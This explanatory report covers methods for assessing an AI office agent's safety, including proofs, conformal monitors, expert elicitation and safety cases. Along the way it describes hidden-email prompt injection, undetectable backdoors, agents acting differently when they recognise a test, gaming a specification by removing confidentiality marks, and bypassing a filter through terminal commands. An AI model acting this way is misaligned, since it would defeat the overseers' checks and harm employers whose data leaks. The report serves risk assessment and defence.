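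In the competition problems closest to office work, a small network sorts sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every set of numbers inside a box that contains many rewordings of one sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

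Attempts to prove properties of language models are at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests of whether the output of two old, small models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2 (124 million parameters), stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method needed a safety multiplier, and raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 eliminated the unsound results but cut the success rate in the headline test from 54% to 40%. The researchers checked the multiplier by searching for errors in 450 cases, so the result is partly a test and partly a proof. *BlockCert* (2025) goes up to a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A computer checked its central theorem, but one of the theorem's premises is assumed and others come from measurements on a set of prompts. The paper expressly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

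Nobody can currently prove much about the model inside the office agent. Even a proof that small numerical changes never alter the model's next word would fall far short of proving that the agent never sends a salary file to the wrong person.

### Conformal prediction

Two of the 2026 competition tools offer conformal prediction for networks too large to verify exactly. This method gives a probabilistic guarantee and doesn't require looking inside the network. The office agent's developer could use it to set the alarm level of a monitor.

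Suppose the developer has recorded $n$ unauthorised actions during a pilot project, and the monitor gives each one a score $s$ for how harmless it looks. The developer picks a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold $q$ at the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean "round up". From then on, any action that scores $q$ or less has to wait for a person's approval. The coverage guarantee is that the monitor stops the next unauthorised action with probability

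$$P(s_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 recorded actions and a miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the next unauthorised action comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 95 at least 95% of the time. This works for any monitor, but a bad one will also hold up a great many harmless actions.

With $n$ recorded cases, the developer can't guarantee a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$. The 95% is an average over the sets of 99 actions that the developer might have recorded, so an unlucky set gives less protection.

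The more serious weakness is the condition that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose the monitor catches every unauthorised email but only half of the unauthorised terminal commands. If 90% of the unauthorised actions in the pilot were emails, it catches 95% overall. At a customer where half of the unauthorised actions are terminal commands, it catches 75%. An attacker who has learned what looks harmless to the monitor can reduce the figure further. Deliberately difficult cases from red-teaming don't meet the condition either. The developer can reset the threshold with cases from the new conditions, but only after enough of them have occurred.

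### Proofs about consequences

The proofs above are about a network's output, but an employer cares about what happens in the office. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the two with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation stays below some limit.

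For the office agent, the world model would have to predict who will read a document after the agent files it in a shared folder. The specification might be that no confidential document reaches anyone without the right to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They put automated red-teaming at level 4 and want at least level 8.

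An obvious objection is that nobody can define "harm" precisely enough. The paper concedes that people disagree about borderline cases, and that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. A measurable substitute may work until a capable system optimises for it. If the specification forbids sending out any document marked "confidential", an agent under pressure to finish a task could satisfy it by removing the mark before sending the document.

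Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts, and that AI can help people write and criticise specifications. The first reply is only partly convincing. The tests of the office agent also needed a written definition of an unauthorised action, but a person can apply it to a case its author didn't foresee. A proof needs the definition in mathematical form beforehand.

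Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Proponents answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an agent whose tasks take 50 steps, meeting the 1 in 100,000 claim this way would require $\epsilon$ to be at most about 1 in 5 million. If that figure has to come from testing, the zero-failure rule requires 15 million steps without an error, or 300,000 tasks. Testing the agent directly would take the same number of tasks, so the proof saves no testing on the first version. It could save a lot on later versions, because a world model that has passed its tests can be reused.

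The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate world model, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be so, but people might be unable to read or check them. The paper accepts that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability.

### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), co-authored by Yoshua Bengio, sets out the mathematics of a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail starts with a list of theories about how the world works and gives each theory $i$ a prior probability $P(i)$, which it updates as data $Z$ come in. One theory on the list, $i^*$, is true, but nobody knows which.

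The proof rests on the fact that data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its updated probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. The true probability of harm $H$ from an action therefore satisfies

$$P(H \mid i^*, Z) \le \max_i \frac{P(i \mid Z)\,P(H \mid i, Z)}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

The right side depends on which theory is true only through $P(i^*)$. The guardrail blocks an action if this bound is above a chosen limit.

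The bound can be very cautious. Suppose the true theory had a prior of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, so the divisor is 0.0005. If the guardrail now assigns almost all its probability to a theory under which the risk of harm is 1 in a million, the bound is still 1 in 500. A tighter version excludes theories that the data have made improbable enough and uses the highest risk estimate among the rest. If none of those estimates exceeds 1 in a million, the bound doesn't either.

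Both versions require someone to guess a prior for the true theory. If the guess is 1% and the real value is one in a billion, the calculated bound guarantees nothing. The true theory must also be among those considered, and someone has to define $H$. Exact updating over a rich set of theories usually takes too much computing power, so a working guardrail would approximate it with neural networks, whose errors the theorem doesn't cover.

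Bengio's newer work tries to make the predictor itself trustworthy. In July 2026 his non-profit, LawZero, released a paper, summarised in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper describes a "Scientist AI" trained with rewards for explaining data and never for what happens as a result of its answers. It gives a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Separate, auditable code would carry out any actions, and a guardrail would withhold answers that look too risky. The argument concerns a training method, so an assessor would also need evidence that a real training run met the conditions.

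No finished system exists to check this on. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments committed C$300 million to LawZero in September 2026. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the Scientist AI as being built.

The largest public programme on guaranteed safety has changed course. ARIA, a British research agency, hired David Dalrymple to run "Safeguarded AI", which set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to develop a specialised one had become less worthwhile. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the programme moved £18 million to verification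 tools, and that a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and ends in 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a firewall with a proof of correctness.

This replaces the goal of proving that an AI system behaves well with the more modest one of having AI systems help prove that ordinary software works. This is sensible because researchers already know how to do such proofs and the obstacle is the labour. It also changes what people have to check, since, according to Ammann, trust then depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

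### Limits that are themselves proved

Some results show what no assessor can do. The simplest concerns black-box testing, where the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs. For any finite list of tests, some possible system passes them all and misbehaves on another input. If the office agent leaked files whenever a task contained one particular string of eight letters and digits, 300,000 random strings would have about a 1 in 9 million chance of including it, because there are about 2.8 trillion such strings.

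A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that a secret kind of input triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model such that no feasible amount of black-box testing reveals it. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security. For certain training methods, they also showed that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. That result also rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, and because it covers only specific algorithms, it doesn't show that every large language model could hide a backdoor this well.

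*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the secret inputs that trigger the backdoor, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of the secret inputs, and an assessor usually has none before release. The theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor, so it doesn't help anyone find out whether a model has one.

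These results mean that an assessor can't confirm by testing that the agent contains no planted behaviour, particularly if the developer bought the model from someone else. They don't rule out the claim that the agent takes at most 1 unauthorised action in 100,000 ordinary tasks, because a trigger that staff never type by accident adds almost nothing to that rate. The trigger matters a great deal, however, if the conditions of use include attackers.

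### What the agent's developer could prove

The permission filter is a better candidate for proof than the model. It can be a short piece of ordinary code that receives every action the agent proposes, looks up the user's rights and carries out only what they allow. The property to prove is

$$\text{for every user } u \text{ and action } a:\quad \text{executed}(u, a) \Rightarrow \text{permitted}(u, a)$$

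The proof assumes nothing about the agent's proposals, so it holds however the model behaves, even if the model detects a test or contains a backdoor. Dalrymple and colleagues say engineers could now prove a similar property, that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

The assessor still has to check that the table of permissions is correct, that the proof applies to the version of the filter that customers run, and that every action passes through that filter. The terminal tool is the most likely exception, since a single command can start a program that sends files on its own. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an assessor shouldn't assume there are no other routes.

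The proof also covers only part of the claim, because the filter can enforce the employer's permissions but not the user's instructions. If a user may email all her colleagues, the filter won't block a message addressed to the wrong one, so the assessor still has to test for such mistakes.

A filter that has been proved correct makes those tests easier to pass. Suppose an agent with a faulty filter takes an unauthorised action in 1 of 200,000 tasks, and in 80% of these cases the filter let through something it should have blocked. With a correct filter, the rate falls to 1 in a million, if blocked attempts don't count as failures. The agent's chance of getting through 300,000 tasks without a failure rises from 22% to 74%, but the developer still has to run the same number of tasks.

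For the most serious failures, a proof can replace tests too large to run, such as the 30 million clean tasks needed to support the promise about leaking the client database. The filter could limit the agent to opening 100 client records per task. If the agent keeps nothing between tasks and has no other way to reach the records, it can't leak more than 100 of them in any one task, however it disguises what it sends.

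## Using expert judgement to estimate what a system will do

An attacker could hide an instruction in an email, such as "send me the client list", hoping the office agent will obey it. The developer can test how often the agent obeys such instructions, but these tests don't show how many attackers will send them. Assessors use expert estimates when a harm depends on what people decide to do, when no comparable system has been in use before, or when a harm is too rare to appear in any practical test.

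Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They think expert estimates are increasingly used in AI partly to make up for evaluations that don't measure what a risk assessment needs. They also point out that experts struggle to give informed estimates without any data. So the assessor should first collect the available test results and incident reports, and ask the experts only about what is missing.

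### Running an elicitation

A structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe one for AI risks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have tried it mainly on cyberattacks. The hidden-email attack on the office agent can serve as an example.

The assessor has to find people who understand both AI and the harm in question, and few people do. For the email attack, the panel might include an email fraud investigator and someone who breaks into AI agents professionally. It shouldn't consist only of people the developer pays, since experts can come to favour the side that hired them. Generalist forecasters with good track records are a possible substitute, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether such forecasters can judge these technical matters.

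Next, the assessor splits the question into parts that an expert can estimate. Murray and colleagues use the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. Leaving out the damage, the experts might estimate the following for the office agent:

| Part | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers who try this in a year | 20 |
| Attempts by each | 50 |
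| Chance that the agent reads the email | 10% |
| Chance that it then obeys | 2% |
| Chance that the permission filter lets the action through | 5% |

Multiplying these numbers gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, or about a 10% chance of at least one. Splitting the estimate shows where a better number would help most, and the developer can replace the 2% with a test result.

Splitting also multiplies errors. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of 2, the answer is too low by a factor of 32. If each is off by a factor of 2 but the directions are random, the typical error is only a factor of about 5. Errors in the same direction are quite likely here, because an expert who underestimates AI-assisted attackers will probably do so at every step. Murray and colleagues also mention that with very fine splits, each expert may picture a different attack, and the combined numbers then don't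 describe any one of those attacks.

The experts then make their estimates in private, so that nobody follows the first or most senior speaker. For each part, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for all four reduces overconfidence. The experts next compare their estimates and reasons, and can revise their own numbers in private before the assessor combines the results.

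This procedure is called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It modifies the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study the experts never meet. A coordinator collects anonymous answers, sends everyone a summary with the reasons, and repeats this until the answers settle. IDEA lets the experts talk to each other to clarify the wording and share evidence, but doesn't ask them to agree.

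Murray and colleagues also checked whether an expert reviewer was paying attention. They sent him twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning, and he objected to all three. He was only one reviewer, but any assessor could repeat the check with little effort. The full procedure is much more demanding, as experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model.

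### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a different way to combine experts' judgements, known as the classical model. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the assessor knows and the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The assessor uses these values to give each expert two scores.

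The calibration score measures how well the expert's probabilities match the results. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If $p_i$ are these expected shares and $s_i$ the shares observed over $N$ questions, the mismatch is

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. An overconfident expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006.

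The information score measures how much an expert commits to. For each question it compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over the whole plausible range:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the range that bin $i$ covers. Suppose the range is 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The assessor averages this over the questions.

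An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the assessor can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off. Narrow ranges seldom make up for being wrong too often. For example, if the overconfident expert above always gives narrower ranges than the calibrated one, the calibrated expert still gets about 97% of the weight.

For the office agent, the test questions could come from unpublished results on earlier agents, such as how often one obeyed hidden instructions. The method assumes that an expert who does well on these questions will also do well on the real question. This assumption is hard to check for rare harms, because they are rare in the test questions too. Murray and colleagues weight all their experts equally.

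### Combining three estimates

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a hidden email will make the agent send out the client database within a year. They answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The simple average is

$$\frac{0.1\% + 1\% + 20\%}{3} \approx 7.0\%$$

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so the three experts' odds are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/4. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives

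$$\left(\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.0136$$

which is a probability of about 1.3%.

The simple average is correct if one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. The one-third chance that the risk is 20% then contributes almost all of the average. The geometric mean of odds treats the experts' answers as noisy measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by it. If the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average stays at 7.0% but the geometric mean falls to 0.3%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said.

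The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently than the simple average. If a discovery multiplies each expert's odds by 5, it also multiplies the combined odds by 5, whereas the odds implied by the simple average rise only by a factor of about 3.4. Neither rule accounts for where the estimates came from. If all three experts read the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If each has separate evidence for a low risk, the combined estimate should be lower than either rule gives.

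An employer who will accept a risk of up to 5% would reject the agent under one rule and buy it under the other. The assessor should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates, and publish the individual estimates along with the combined one. The assessor should also ask the third expert why they said 20%. If the expert has a specific way around the permission filter in mind, that should be tested before the estimates are averaged.

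### How well experts have predicted AI results

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. It contradicted the usual expectation, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), that such training changes how a model performs the trained task and little else. Before publishing, the team showed researchers a list of possible experimental results with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

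Mixing real and invented results was a good precaution, because people who know the outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. But the researchers rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they would have given the real results a 1% or a 20% chance. A numerical forecast would also have needed to specify how misalignment would be scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that measured rates of misalignment depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that a model whose general abilities have been damaged can look misaligned.

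A trial by METR collected numerical forecasts from outside experts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI tools on each task. The researchers described the design to the experts in detail and offered most of them up to $50, and some up to $100, for an accurate forecast.

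| Who estimated | Effect of AI tools on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

No way of averaging these forecasts would have helped, because the typical forecast in every group had the wrong sign. The programmers knew their work, and their predictions of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions about task length would therefore have given the programmers a large weight on a question they got wrong.

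This was only one question about one group of programmers, and 88 experts making the same mistake is weaker evidence than 88 separate failures. The tools have also changed since. In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI tools now seemed to reduce the time tasks took by 18% for programmers from the original trial (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

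METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025. But the update shows that an assessor who wants to score experts' forecasts needs an outcome that can still be measured when the forecasts are scored.

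People who know this record may be more careful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

Forecasts of benchmark results, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) estimated when AI would reach several milestones. The experts put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks.

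The experts expected too little of AI on examination questions and too much of it in a familiar codebase, so a simple correction, such as halving every estimate, won't work. The office agent's assessor is mostly asking the second kind of question, about a system working among people and old files. The evidence on that kind comes largely from a single trial, so the assessor should treat expert estimates of the agent's behaviour as rough even when the experts agree.

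### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also forecast, and on some research questions they do better than people. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave forecasters pairs of research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. In language processing, a system built on GPT-4.1, with extra training and a tool for finding papers, was right 64.4% of the time. Human experts, drawn from a group of 25, were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models (8 billion parameters) on the same kind of question.

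*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found a similar advantage in another field. Like the human experts, the models were right more often when they were confident, so an assessor could set aside the answers given with low confidence.

Choosing the better of two ideas is much easier than estimating the probability of a rare failure. A forecaster could rank two versions of the office agent correctly and still be wrong about both failure rates by a factor of 100. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate probabilities by having a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaging the answers. When they based the estimates on two different benchmarks of similar skills, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The model's estimates closely tracked those of one group of human experts but not those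 of a second group.

This shows that the method is consistent, but a biased method can also be consistent. Five characters played by one model share its training data and blind spots, so averaging their estimates removes much less error than averaging those of five people would. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. A model that recognised the purpose of the exercise might even skew its answers. The researchers would combine model estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not accept an estimate that no person takes responsibility for.

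### From benchmark scores to estimates of risk

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much harm a model could do. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to connect the two. In their scenario, a criminal group tries to develop malware and install it at a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

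The experts looked at five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a language model that could solve this exercise but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes for a private estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

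The range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that came to different conclusions. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard exercises would help criminals with limited skills a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than exercises and that using a model well is itself a rare skill. These are the estimates for the second-hardest exercise:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
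|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Within each group the estimates moved closer together, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. An assessor who saw only one group would have mistaken its agreement for evidence that its estimates were accurate. Five experts are too few to show much about discussion in general, but the result is a good reason to run two panels and compare them. The two groups could also try adversarial collaboration, in which they agree on an experiment to settle their disagreement.

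The question's wording also caused problems. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood it. Others asked whether the model could solve an exercise every time or just once, and how well defended the company was. The office agent's claim needed the same kind of detail before anyone could test it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. A computer draws a value for every part of a scenario from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. The result depends on which scenarios someone thought to include. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe concluded that many current models of this kind give only a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model can therefore show that a system is too dangerous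 to release, but not that it is safe.

### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Critics object that such figures are guesses that look like measurements. Jackson and colleagues report this concern from their workshop. When the data are poor, a detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy", and a small change in one assumption can reverse its conclusion. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as insurers can with flood models, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

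Murray and colleagues reply that describing a risk in words is worse than giving a number. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage doesn't change, people can see that the model is wrong. A prediction that AI will increase the damage "significantly" could fit almost any result. Whoever approves the agent without a number is still guessing, because they have implicitly judged the risk to be low enough. When OpenAI's testers said that a GPT-4o update felt slightly off, they gave no estimate that anyone could weigh against the good test results.

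The reply is convincing for predictions that someone will be able to check. It is much weaker for the main estimate in a catastrophe model, because the model is meant to prevent the event that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model when the whole can't be checked, and the office agent's assessor can do this soon after release. The experts' estimates imply about 80 hidden-email attempts a month. If the assessor finds 800 in the mail logs, and the other estimates still hold, the expected number of successful attacks a year rises from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of at least one in a year rises from about 10% to 63%.

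## Building the safety argument and having outsiders attack it

The office agent's developer now has test results, a red-team report, a proof about the permission filter and a few expert estimates. It still needs a safety case, which explains how this evidence fits together and why it supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models do the same, to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

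### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a format that Lee and colleagues describe. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test log. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Authors break a large claim down into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. For the office agent, a sketch might look like this:

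| Smaller claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took no unauthorised action in 300,000 unrelated test tasks | Test log and scoring rule | The automatic scorer overlooks some leaks |
| The test tasks resemble customers' work | Comparison with logs from a pilot project | No pilot customer used the terminal |
| The agent behaves no worse when it takes the work to be real | Replayed pilot tasks, compared with the originals | The agent recognises the replay as a test |
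| Customers run the same version, tools and filter as the testers | Release records | A customer has switched the filter off |
| The filter carries out only permitted actions | Proof of the filter's code | A terminal command starts a program that bypasses the filter |

The main claim is still that the agent takes an unauthorised action in at most 1 of 100,000 tasks. If the first four rows are true, the test tasks can be treated as a random sample of real work, so the zero-failure bound also applies to customers' tasks. The proof about the filter separately supports the claim, but only the part about the employer's permissions.

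Lee and colleagues explain that this format suits aircraft better than learned systems because an aircraft's design stays fixed between certifications and engineers can list its likely failures from the design. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A company that builds on someone else's model also may not control its updates, so the row about versions could become false without the company changing anything.

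### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

The right-hand column of the table lists defeaters, specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a customer having switched the filter off. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, if the scorer overlooks leaks, the agent may still be safe, but we can no longer conclude that from the clean log.

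Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, aims for "indefeasible" confidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that this means no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The developer can answer a defeater with evidence or narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. Any remaining doubt needs a risk estimate, and someone has to accept that risk openly.

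The method also requires a written justification for each step of the argument. To weigh a piece of evidence, the assessor asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the office agent's reasoning never mentions being tested. The assessor might put the probability of this at 95% if the agent behaves the same in tests and in real work, and at 80% if it doesn't, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. An assessor who started out 50% confident that the agent behaves the same in both would then be only about 54% confident.

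Critics can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. For the office agent, they might argue that the developer has almost no evidence about customers who use it for server maintenance, because the pilot contained no terminal work and the filter can't detect everything a terminal command does.

### Two lines of evidence with the same weakness

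Developers often add a second line of evidence when they aren't sure of the first. Suppose the agent's clean test log and the replay of pilot tasks each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the two can go wrong only for unrelated reasons, there is a 1% chance that both are misleading.

But suppose the same automatic scorer checked both, and there is an 8% chance that it can't recognise some common kind of leak. If so, both lines fail together. Let $r$ be the chance that one line fails for some other reason when the scorer is sound. Since each line has a total failure chance of 10%,

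$$0.08 + 0.92\,r = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.022$$

and the chance that both fail is

$$0.08 + 0.92\,r^2 \approx 0.080$$

Adding the replay reduced the chance of being misled from 10% to about 8%, though the developer may have hoped for 1%. A third line of evidence that used the same scorer would only reduce that chance from 8.04% to 8.00%. Testing the scorer on planted leaks would help much more. If the testing cut the chance of a faulty scorer to 2%, the chance that both lines fail would also fall to about 2%. The proof about the filter doesn't depend on the scorer, which makes it more valuable than its narrow coverage suggests.

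In practice nobody can measure the 8%. An assessor can still find the overlap by listing the assumptions each piece of evidence depends on and looking for any that appear more than once.

### The review of DeepMind's case on scheming

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had goals its developers didn't intend. They reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. Their tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities, though lacking either one would be enough for their argument to hold.

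Barrett and colleagues published an outside review in April 2026. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They took these steps:

1. They studied safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 method.
2. Each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts.
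3. They examined the scope and purpose of the case and checked its logic step by step.
4. They drew up a model of the whole system, with eleven components such as memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered one of the eleven, the language model.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail.
6. They weighed the test results, read the cited literature and looked for counter-examples.
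7. They wrote three counter-cases.

The main claim was imprecise. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In the paper's diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm, but in the abstract it was only "almost certainly incapable" of it. DeepMind also expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but during that time it would be trying to improve some of the same abilities because they make a model more useful.

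### Counter-examples and the weight of the tests

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth because ordinary oversight already prevents human employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases where that oversight had failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the normal controls and caused severe harm without anyone needing to hide anything.

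CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute the general premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for that premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees.

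The tests also provided less evidence than a reader would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support, one in which the model had to hide the traces of its actions and one in which it had to get forbidden content past a monitor.

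The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth or situational awareness on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claims that matter for deployment, that the model lacks these abilities when people use it. A model might fail the tests because it is bad at planning or using tools. It might also pick up the missing knowledge in use, from its instructions or from memory that builds up over many sessions, and the tests covered neither.

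They gave these verdicts in words because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They learned from the weighing exercise but did not find its results directly useful. Their experience is a reason to doubt that Assurance 2.0 will turn such evidence into a number.

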